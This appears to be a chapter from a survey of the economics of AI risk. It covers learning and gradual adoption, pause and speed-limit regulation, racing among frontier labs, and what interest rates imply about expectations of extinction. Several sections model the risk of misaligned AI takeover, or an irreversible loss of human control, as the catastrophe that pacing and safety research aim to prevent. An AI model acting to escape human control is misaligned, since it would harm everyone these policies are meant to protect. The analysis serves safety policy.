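Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner knows how dangerous each level of technology is, and so does Jones's planner when facing a one-off gamble, but nobody knows this about AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that is unsure whether a new technology is dangerous but learns more over time. They conclude that the society should adopt the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least harm, and speed up as it grows more confident that the technology is safe.

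### Learning from the absence of disaster

Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology has a probability μ of being dangerous. If it is, a disaster will eventually reveal the danger, with a chance of λ each year. From then on, a sector that uses the new technology suffers yearly damage of D times its output, and it has a probability η of never being able to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even once it was clear that they harmed learning. They make damage proportional to output because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, as when an AI that writes better is used to write disinformation.

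Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous, so the belief μ falls:

μ̇ = −λμ(1 − μ)

Suppose μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%. Imagine 100 societies, 20 of which have a dangerous technology. Over 20 years, disaster strikes about 12.6 of those 20, which leaves 7.4 dangerous cases among the 87.4 societies that have seen no disaster. Each of these societies should therefore put the probability of danger at 7.4/87.4, or 8.4%. After 40 years without a disaster, the probability falls to 3.3%.

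In this model, information arrives at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the new technology. Delaying adoption in a sector therefore reduces output somewhat but doesn't slow learning.

### When a sector should switch

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the planner should let a sector use it when

Yₙ − Yₒ > μλη × [Yₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (D − 1)Yₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

where Yₒ and Yₙ are the sector's output with the old and the new technology, and gₒ and gₙ are their growth rates. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the cost of being stuck, which consists of the old technology's output, lost for ever, and the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output.

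Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4%, gₒ at 2% and η at 50%, and let D range from 1 to 5 across sectors. Both technologies start with the same output. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, a sector with a D of 2 should still wait after 20 years, because switching would raise its output by 12.7% but the expected loss is 27.5% of its old output. After 30 years, the sector should switch, because the gain is 19.7% and the expected loss has fallen to 17.9%.

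The same rule gives the share of all sectors that should be using the technology, provided there has been no disaster:

| Years | Belief that the technology is dangerous | Share of sectors, growth of 2.6% | Share of sectors, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 13% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

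Adoption accelerates because the damage a planner can tolerate is roughly proportional to 1/μ. When the belief μ falls from 8% to 4%, tolerable damage doubles, and when it falls from 4% to 2%, tolerable damage doubles again, so many more sectors can adopt the technology. The 2023 working paper describes the adoption path as convex, getting steeper over time, while the published article says "typically convex". If sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology rather than in how much damage they would suffer, learning tends to make the path flatten out instead.

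### Why a better technology may call for more patience

The paper's most surprising result, shown in the two right-hand columns of the table, is that the faster-growing technology takes longer to reach every sector, at about 59 years compared with 43 for the slower-growing one. Its adoption is slightly ahead at first because it soon offers a larger gain.

The reason is the term ρ − gₙ. If a stuck sector loses an amount equal to its current output, and the loss then grows with the technology, then at 2.6% growth the total discounted loss is 1/0.014, or 71 years of current output. At 3.8% growth it is 1/0.002, or 500 years. Faster growth also means that waiting gives up a smaller share of the total future benefit, because more of that benefit lies far ahead. As gₙ approaches ρ, adoption falls to zero.

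This result depends on the damage being permanent and growing as fast as the technology. If a stuck sector had a 5% chance each year of escaping, the faster-growing technology would be fully adopted in about 15 years, compared with 24 for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the result also reverses when damage is smaller than the technology's output. Gradual adoption is still best in that case, and even a small chance that the damage will be large lengthens the wait.

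The model also can't include the growth rates that other economists expect from transformative AI. Its planner values every unit of output equally, however rich people become, so welfare is infinite if gₙ reaches 4%. The calibration adds only 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points to ordinary growth, whereas Jones considers 10% growth and Growiec and Prettner consider 30%. The model could include such rates if the planner's utility were bounded, and the planner would then also gain less from adopting AI quickly.

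### Firms and the choice of regulation

A firm compares the same gains and losses but counts only the damage it would suffer itself. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with private damage equal to the square root of D, so a firm that would do 4 units of damage counts only 2. With 2.6% growth, the share of sectors that adopt the technology within 30 years is then 92% instead of 29%.

Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so the sector that should adopt AI last might adopt it first.

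A tax on using the technology can correct both problems if the government sets it separately for each sector. It should equal the expected damage that the firm ignores:

tax = μλη × (D − private damage) × Yₙ/(ρ − gₙ)

For the firm that counts 2 units of damage out of 4, the tax comes to about 19% of its output after 30 years of 2.6% growth. Without the tax, the firm would already have switched. The tax falls as society becomes more confident but rises as the technology becomes more powerful, and it disappears in the long run only if λ exceeds gₙ.

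A single tax rate for the whole economy can delay firms' adoption of the technology but can't change the order in which they adopt it. If the most dangerous sectors have the most to gain, the government can instead ban the technology in those sectors until a certain date and leave the others free to choose. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox and prove that some version of it always improves on no regulation. The government needs only a rough idea of which sectors are dangerous, like the one in the European Union's AI Act, which has stricter rules for uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Combining a sandbox with a general tax is better than using either alone.

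### If people discover harms only through use

The case for waiting is much weaker if waiting teaches people nothing. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, and that wider use reveals them sooner. He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative assumption "lab learning", because it works as if researchers could discover the danger without anyone using the technology.

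The model, set out in a 2024 draft of the article, has two periods, and the planner chooses how much AI to use in each. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful AI does 4 units of damage, and that the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Without learning, the planner should use AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. The table shows the best level of use in the first period for two probabilities of harm, one below 25% and one above. In the lab cases, researchers have a 50% chance of detecting a harmful AI.

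| How people learn | Can they withdraw AI? | Best first-period use, 20% chance of harm | Best first-period use, 27% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | 0 |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 69% | 45% |
| In a lab | Yes | 100% | 0 |
| In a lab | No | 0 | 0 |

If the probability that AI is harmful is 27%, using it for a single period isn't worthwhile. But if people learn through use and can withdraw AI afterwards, one period of full use reveals whether it is harmful, and the planner should try it at any probability of harm up to 39%. (The draft's formula for this threshold has a minus sign where it should have a plus. That would give 61%, where the expected payoff is negative.) If people can't withdraw AI, learning through use leads an optimistic planner to hold back a little and a pessimistic one to run a partial trial.

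The disagreement is therefore about whether what people learn about a technology depends on how much they use it. If it doesn't, and mistakes are permanent, Acemoglu and Lensman are right to recommend delay. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans accepts that lab tests work for medicines and building materials, but doubts they work when the harm depends on how millions of people respond. A short trial of AI in schools might show that students lose motivation but not show the long-run benefit of personal tutoring. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial and do damage once everyone uses it. Neither assumption can be right for every use of AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman list experiments in a few sectors as a subject for future work.

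### Tests and liability

In the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies how large such experiments should be and who should decide. A developer can release an algorithm to everyone or test it first on a limited number of users. The chance of learning something useful rises quickly with the first few testers and then more slowly. For example, if a test on a million users were certain to be informative, a test on 10,000 might have a 10% chance and one on 250,000 a 50% chance. Some testing is therefore worthwhile whenever an algorithm is too risky to release immediately.

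Without regulation, developers test on too many people and release too readily, because they ignore most of the harm to others and tend to be more optimistic than the public. The usual remedy is to make them pay for any damage. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works perfectly if developers and the public agree about the risk, but not if they disagree. Suppose a product would earn $500 million and a failure would cause $10 billion of damage. If the public puts the chance of failure at 10%, it expects $1 billion of damage and wants to stop the release. A developer who puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only $100 million, so it goes ahead.

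An upfront tax could correct for the developer's optimism, but the government would have to know what the developer believes. Pessimists would pay a lower tax, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic. Bankruptcy weakens liability further, since a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

In the first stage of their solution, the regulator either allows full release or limits the number of test users. In the second, it uses the results to approve the algorithm or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer voluntarily limiting a release.

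"Best possible" here means best according to the public's beliefs. If developers know more than the regulator and are right to be optimistic, liability works better, as Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge. Their treatment of irreversible releases is also too simple. They represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which makes information worthless, so the regulator approves or forbids each algorithm at the start. But in Gans's model, a partial release is useful even if nobody can undo it, because it shows whether to extend AI to everyone else.

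### A speed limit that adapts to the evidence

A regulator may not know whether people learn about AI mainly by using it or mainly by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning, whereas their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considered only learning through use. A company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back. The company gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly. The regulator knows neither the company's exact preferences nor what it has learned privately.

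The regulator first works out how quickly society would choose to scale up the technology, given the public evidence. It then bars the company from going faster than that, and revises the limit as new evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a higher expected payoff in the worst case across all the ways the company might learn.

To see why, suppose first that the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator then can't do better than follow society's preferred path. Now suppose the company has private information and chooses to stay below the ceiling. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that makes it hold back would make society want to hold back too. Its private information therefore can't make society worse off than in the first case.

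Other rules can match this guarantee, but only the speed limit is time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. If the regulator also paid the company to go right up to the limit, for example, it would later want to cancel the payments, because without them the company would be more willing to stop early if it learned something worrying.

The theorem doesn't settle whether Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman are right about speed. The ceiling may rise quickly if people learn mostly through use, or stay low for a long time if they learn mostly by waiting. The regulator still has to judge the likely harms and what public evidence will reveal. The proof covers only a single company and assumes perfect enforcement, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the ceiling and how to monitor it.

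Acemoglu and Lensman add that a speed limit can allow time to make the technology safer, for instance through safety research. Gan notes, however, that state risk from existing systems accumulates in the meantime.

### When nobody would be left to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman base their initial belief of 20% partly on a survey of AI experts about existential risk, but people survive the disaster in their model. The survivors learn that the technology is dangerous, and about half of the sectors using it switch back to the old one. Gans's planner can sometimes withdraw a harmful AI, and Guerreiro and colleagues' regulator can order a developer to do so. After extinction, nobody could do any of this, and no court could collect damages.

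People could still take comfort from each year they survived, though some researchers doubt that they should. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that historical records lead people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers, because nobody survives to look back on one. If survival were no evidence at all, the belief would stay at 20%, and by Acemoglu and Lensman's rule only about 1% of sectors should be using the slower-growing technology after 40 years, instead of 78%. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* accepts that people could never find such a catastrophe in their own past but denies that this biases their estimates.

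The example of the 100 societies supports the denial. Suppose the disaster is extinction. After 20 years, 87.4 societies survive, and only 7.4 of them have a dangerous technology, so the survivors are right to be more confident than they were at the start. But humanity has hardly begun to collect this evidence for AI. As *Existential Risk* notes, our species' long history is little comfort when the threats are new.

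Surviving without a technology doesn't show whether it is deadly, so people would also have to risk extinction to get this evidence. To lower their belief that the technology is deadly from 20% to 8.4%, they would have to accept a 12.6% chance of extinction over the 20 years. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people in a sector can learn without using the technology there. Gans's planner can at least act on bad news, whereas no one would survive extinction to learn from it.

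People can learn about the danger with much less harm from tests and minor accidents. A test that catches 80% of dangerous technologies would lower the estimated probability of danger from 20% to 4.8% for a technology that passed, and a failed test need not kill anyone. An adaptive speed limit can use such warnings if they come early enough. But some dangers may give no sign until AI is powerful or widespread enough to kill everyone. Small trials can't reveal those dangers, however slowly people proceed. Unless researchers find another way to detect them, going ahead is still a one-off gamble, as in Jones's model.

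## Models of pacing and racing at the frontier

Even if small trials can't reveal how dangerous a powerful AI is, slower development might make it safer by giving researchers more time to learn how to control it. Several economists modelled this possibility in 2026. They assume that companies will build very powerful AI, and they study how fast this should happen. In some models a regulator sets the pace, and in others competing companies choose their own.

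### Proposals to slow down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published four options for slowing the leading American companies. Gan analyses them in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an unreviewed preprint:

- a temporary pause, during which all computing power serves customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
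- a rule that companies may use only older models, for example nine months old, to do AI research
- a limit on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors to judge it

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in September that slowing down could allow a year or two more for safety work. The Institute for Progress proposes slowing down if the automation of AI research crosses a risk threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move computing power and staff into serving customers or making further automation safer.

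A country that slows down may lose its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore imagines a regulator who promises that the hazard will never exceed a fixed ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late.

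### A lab that divides its computing power

In Gan's model, a lab's computing power, K, doubles every six months. The lab uses a share i of it to serve customers, x for capability research and s for safety research, and the three shares add up to 1. Capability, F, starts at 0 with an AI that can automate software engineering. It ends at 1 with an AI that outperforms the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It rises at the rate

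Ḟ = φ(F) × √(xK)

where φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F. Because AI helps to build its successors, φ is ten times higher at the end than at the beginning.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

Ṡ = a × σ × y(s)

Here σ is the monthly gain when the lab spends its usual share on safety, and y(s) is how much faster it learns with a different share. The regulator doesn't know a, the true productivity of safety research relative to the value Gan uses.

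The hazard is

δ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is state risk and k(F)Ḟ is transition risk. Safety knowledge reduces both, and every additional 0.69 units halves them. Unlike in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, AI can become safer with time alone, because protection depends on what researchers have already learned. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and the model includes this risk only until F reaches 1.

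The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements. At full speed, a lab uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. It goes from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. About three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. The AI Futures Project also thinks strict outside assessment would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

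Other forecasters are less worried. Gan cites the group Samotsvety, which gives a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers, which give a median of 5 to 10%.

### Whether the regulator can keep both promises

Gan's scenario caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would bring a state risk of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Researchers therefore have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times before that model exists.

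A lab that put all its computing power into safety research would have 20 times the usual amount but, because of diminishing returns, would learn only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving would then take 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings would take about 17.2 months. Development can last up to 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep both promises.

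Even 0.57 is optimistic, because a lab that spent all 30 months on safety research would never develop the final model. Gan therefore looks for a plan that also leaves enough computing power for development.

### Learn first, then develop

The plan is for the lab to stop AI development for 12 months and put all its computing power into safety research. The lab then follows its original development path exactly one year late.

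This works because computing power quadruples during the year. Capability research that would have taken 50% of the lab's original computers takes 12.5% of the larger stock, which leaves 87.5% for safety research while development continues.

The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. This threshold is 21% above the minimum of 0.57, mainly because the minimum excludes transition risk. In this scenario, transition risk is as large as state risk when the final model arrives at full pace, so the lab needs one more halving.

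At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. The 75% chance at full speed assumes the higher, fitted productivity, so the difference at equal productivity is even larger. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the plan leaves a 2% chance.

Under the plan, customers get nothing for 30 months but lose only 13% of the total value of AI services over five years, because most of that value comes later, when AI is more capable and computers are more plentiful. The 13% figure assumes that the services arrive with or without the plan. After accounting for the risk that a loss of control ends them, customers can expect about 80% of the full value under the plan and less than a third at full speed.

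A regulator with better evidence could require less of the lab. If it knew that productivity was at least the fitted value, the lab could learn for seven and a half months and then keep serving customers during development. The loss would fall to 4.1% of five-year services, and the risk would be 8%.

The plan depends on lessons from today's weaker models still being useful for much stronger ones. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete, safety research has to be 1.07 times as productive as Gan assumes, and the plan fails at the fitted value. Researchers who think the important problems will appear only in very capable models have good reason to doubt the plan.

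A lower initial risk doesn't change the 0.57 and 0.69 if the regulator lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. For a full-speed risk of 5%, the ceiling would have to be 0.0018 a month. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra and the code, and reports checking all of the output.

### A ceiling can permit a great deal of risk

A lab that stayed at the hazard ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would face a 77% chance of catastrophe, so the ceiling alone guarantees very little safety. Risk depends far more on how the lab meets the ceiling. Gan also simulates a lab that develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling and only then slows down. This lab has the same ceiling, 12-month delay and fitted productivity as the lab that learns first, but its risk is 64.5% instead of 2%, because its model is already very dangerous during the extra months, when the other lab's is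 still fairly safe.

The next table shows how much different rules reduce the 75% risk when each causes a 12-month delay.

| Rule | Percentage points, fitted productivity | Percentage points, a quarter of that productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Pause, with research computers moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Pause, with all computers serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
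| Ceiling, with a slowdown only when necessary | 10.5 | −24.5 |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 |

Negative numbers are increases in risk. When safety research achieves little, the last two rules mostly prolong the most dangerous period. The two rules that move computing power into safety research early reduce risk in both columns.

If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the risk by 5.4 points, but a 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points. The lab's computers would multiply during the pause, so the lab would then pass through the dangerous stages faster. This benefit depends on transition risk rising only in proportion to speed, which corresponds to ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. With a higher ζ, the faster progress after the pause could be more dangerous than steady progress.

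### How long to wait

A month's delay makes AI safer if the extra knowledge removes more hazard than the month adds. At the start of Gan's scenario, the cumulative hazard still ahead is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% risk. A month of safety research at the usual level lowers it by about 0.119. The existing model adds only 0.002 during that month, so the net reduction is 0.117. As development proceeds, the existing model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead for research to remove. After about 16 months, a pause adds more hazard than it removes.

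Delaying a pause can reduce risk more than pausing immediately. If safety research becomes three times as productive with stronger models and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start a 12-month pause is after about nine months. Pausing then cuts the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause.

A planner should wait as long as the fall in risk outweighs the losses from waiting. Gan attributes this basic condition to Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) and to Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the paper that compares the gamble to surgery. Gan measures both the benefit of waiting and the losses only in terms of the risk of catastrophe. A full account of the losses would also include the wealth that people go without and the deaths that AI might have prevented.

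Jones's one-off model gives a rough idea of how much those deaths matter. In one example, γ = 2 and AI brings 10% growth but has a 3% chance of killing everyone. If the AI doesn't affect ordinary mortality, the planner should wait another year as long as the delay lowers the risk below 2.86%. If it also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the delay has to lower the risk below 2.4%. The required reduction rises from 0.14 to 0.6 percentage points, mainly because the AI would have prevented the deaths of 0.5% of the population that year, or about 40 million people worldwide.

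The deaths from delay are a serious loss, but a productive pause would easily justify them. If the initial risk is 5% and a 12-month pause cuts the hazard in the same proportion as in Gan's scenario, the risk falls to 1.9%. That reduction of 3.1 percentage points is more than five times what the planner requires. But if safety research achieves little, or earlier delays have already removed most of the risk, the deaths are a strong reason to proceed.

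### A race between three labs

The models so far treat the rival only as a deadline, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets competing labs choose their own speed. Each of N labs chooses a fixed share of computing power, x, for capability research. A higher share means an earlier arrival date, T(x), and usually a higher cumulative hazard, H(x). Safety research stays at 5% of computing power, and the model excludes profits from serving customers during development.

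Lab n chooses x to maximise

exp(−average of H over all labs) × e^(−ρT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, since a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all of them. The second discounts the reward by the time it takes to arrive. In the third, B is what every surviving lab is worth, Π is an extra prize for the market leader, and p is the lab's chance of winning that prize:

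p = e^(−κT) / (sum of e^(−κT) over all labs)

The parameter κ measures how much arriving early raises a lab's chance of winning. Gan uses 0.075 a month, so a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

Now suppose that a lab considers arriving one month later. With three labs, it creates a third of the total hazard, so its delay removes only a third as much hazard as a delay by all three would. Its reward arrives a month later, which costs 0.25% at the model's discount rate. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs another 2.5% when the prize makes up half of the industry's value. The lab therefore waits only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25 percentage points (a fall of 0.0825). In general, the required reduction is

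Nρ + κ(N−1)π

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

If a common rule sets the same speed for every lab, they all arrive together, so slowing down doesn't change any lab's chance of winning, and their joint delay removes the full amount of hazard. To maximise their combined payoff, the labs should wait whenever a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, one thirty-third of the reduction a racing lab requires.

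| Situation | Share for capability research | Months of development | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| An early arrival doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
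| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Competition for the prize and indifference to other labs' losses reinforce each other. Ending the competition would remove 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, but making each lab count all the hazard it creates would remove 42 points even if the competition continued. Blaming the competition for nine-tenths of the gap is therefore misleading. Gan averages over both orders of removal and attributes 65% of the gap to the competition, or 44% if the initial risk is 25% instead of 75%.

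### What the race model assumes

The 18 months and 75% for racing labs are inputs to the model rather than predictions. Gan takes them from the AI Futures Project's scenario and chooses κ so that labs want to race at that speed. The model adds an estimate of how much slower labs would move under a common rule.

No value of κ works if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard that labs ignore would push them above a 50% research share even without a prize. This form of the model therefore can't represent the beliefs of the typical AI researcher in the surveys. It also fails if development at full speed takes less than about 13 months.

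The common rule considers only the labs' payoffs, and by a rough calculation a social planner would go even more slowly. The labs lose 0.25% of their payoff for every month they wait because they receive nothing until the end, but people can enjoy their lives in the meantime. With Jones's numbers, γ = 2 and an AI that halves the death rate, a planner would wait another month if it cut cumulative hazard by about 0.05 percentage points, or about 0.09 with log utility, whereas the labs would jointly require 0.25.

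### How to slow a race

One responsible lab can't achieve much alone in this model. If it slows to the common rule's speed, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it applied to every lab. A voluntary agreement would also break down, since each lab would gain by secretly speeding up again.

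Requiring more safety research reduces the risk, but labs respond by racing harder. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk falls to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so he expects it to reduce the risk without slowing the race.

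A less obvious remedy is for every lab to publish its capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's work would bring all of them closer to the same danger, so they would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs would be tempted to keep their best ideas secret. Foreign rivals could also use the published research, a possibility the model leaves out.

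### When racing is worse than nobody winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. The risk also rises with the number of labs in Gan's model, even though each new lab there brings its own computers.

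Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though its expected value to them is negative. For example, suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe costs every firm 10, and AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. The winner can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2. A firm that lets its rival win faces the same danger without the prize and can expect −2. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather build it than leave it to the other.

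More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the danger on one side of the critical size and increase it on the other. Mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare in some circumstances, but none of them is right for every market.

### Whether rivals can restrain each other

In Gan's race, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it, so it can't punish a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed as they go. A safety threshold rises steadily, whatever the firms do. Whenever the more capable firm is above it, both face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. Firms can avoid this risk by pacing themselves, which means advancing no faster than the threshold allows.

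The outcome depends on the risk of disaster, how fast safety improves and the profits firms earn along the way. An equilibrium is a situation in which no firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Racing is the only equilibrium when these factors are low, and pacing is the only one when they are high. In between, either can happen, and firms may pace if they expect each other to. These results assume that firms respond only to the current state of the race. When firms can also respond to its history, a low risk still leads to endless racing and a high risk still rules it out. Gan's conclusion that voluntary restraint must fail is therefore too strong for firms that can observe and respond to each other, at least when they believe the danger is great.

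Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a rival then discovers too late that the other firm has raced ahead. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms should be open about what their internal systems can do.

Openness can also increase risk. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that competitors who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly even and cut corners on safety to win. Under most assumptions, more decisive races are also at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, where "decisive" means that a small lead gives a much better chance of winning. Gan's numbers are consistent with this, since halving κ lowers the risk from 75% to 49% and doubling it raises the risk to 81%. Openness probably helps most when firms already have an agreement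 to protect, and it may do harm when two evenly matched firms have none.

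## Extinction risk in interest rates, saving and asset prices

People who expect to be far richer or dead in 20 years have little or no reason to save for that time. If enough people held either belief, fewer would lend and interest rates would rise. Several economists have therefore looked in financial markets for signs of what investors expect from AI.

### Interest rates with a chance of extinction

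Consider a person who can either consume a dollar now or lend it for a year. Consuming it adds u′(c₀) to utility. Lending it at the real interest rate r (the rate after inflation) returns e^r dollars next year, each worth u′(c₁). But the person discounts next year's utility at the rate ρ, and humanity survives until then only with probability e^(−m), where m is the extinction hazard. People who are content with the amount they save must find the two choices equally good:

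u′(c₀) = e^(r − ρ − m) u′(c₁)

Economists call this the Euler equation. With Jones's utility function, u′(c) is c^(−γ), so if consumption grows at rate g, next year's dollar adds e^(−γg) times as much utility as today's. The equation then becomes

r = ρ + m + γg

The interest rate does not depend on ū, the constant that sets the value of being alive, so it can reflect how likely people think extinction is, but not how bad they think it would be.

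With ρ at 1%, the formula gives these results:

| What people expect | Interest rate, γ = 1 | Interest rate, γ = 2 | Price today of $100 in 30 years, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth and no extinction risk | 3% | 5% | $41 |
| 2% growth and a 2% yearly hazard | 5% | 7% | $22 |
| 10% growth and no extinction risk | 11% | 21% | $3.70 |

Fast growth and extinction both push the rate up, so a high rate alone wouldn't show which of them people expected.

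People are rarely certain of either. Suppose that γ is 1 and investors see a 10% chance of 10% growth from now on and a 90% chance of 2% growth. The bond is then worth $37, the weighted average of $3.70 with fast growth and $41 with slow growth, and its yield is 3.3% instead of 3%. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would have about the same effect. The yield rises to about 5% only when the chance of either outcome reaches 50%. Long-term rates are therefore a good way to tell whether investors think a transformation is likely, but not whether they give it a 10% chance.

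### Reading low rates as a forecast

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that because 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong. They expanded the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which defines transformative AI as technology that raises growth above 30% a year. At 30% growth, with log utility and a ρ of 1%, the real interest rate would be 31%, far higher than any in modern experience.

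The paper's evidence comes mainly from inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so economists can observe real rates without estimating expected inflation. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by about half a point. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues extrapolate from this pattern to calculate that the American real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of only 2.6% a year over the next decade. They warn that this calculation takes the pattern "far too seriously", because the pattern comes from four similar countries and overlapping periods.

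If the Euler equation alone determined the half-point response, γ would be about 0.5, well below the values most of the risk models use. Errors in measuring expected growth could explain part of the difference. Even with a γ of 0.5, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by 14 points.

The paper relies on studies of individual mortality risk to show how people respond to danger. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Fear of nuclear war would be a closer comparison with extinction, but the evidence is limited, and the paper's summary of it is inconsistent about whether frightened people saved more or less.

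### Why rates might stay low anyway

An investor who expects rapid growth can bet on it by borrowing long-term bonds and selling them. If the real yield on a 30-year bond rises from 2% to 4%, its price falls by 45%, and the investor can buy the bonds back for less than they sold for. But the investor may have to wait years for other people to change their minds, and may collect the profit just as everyone is becoming rich and money matters less.

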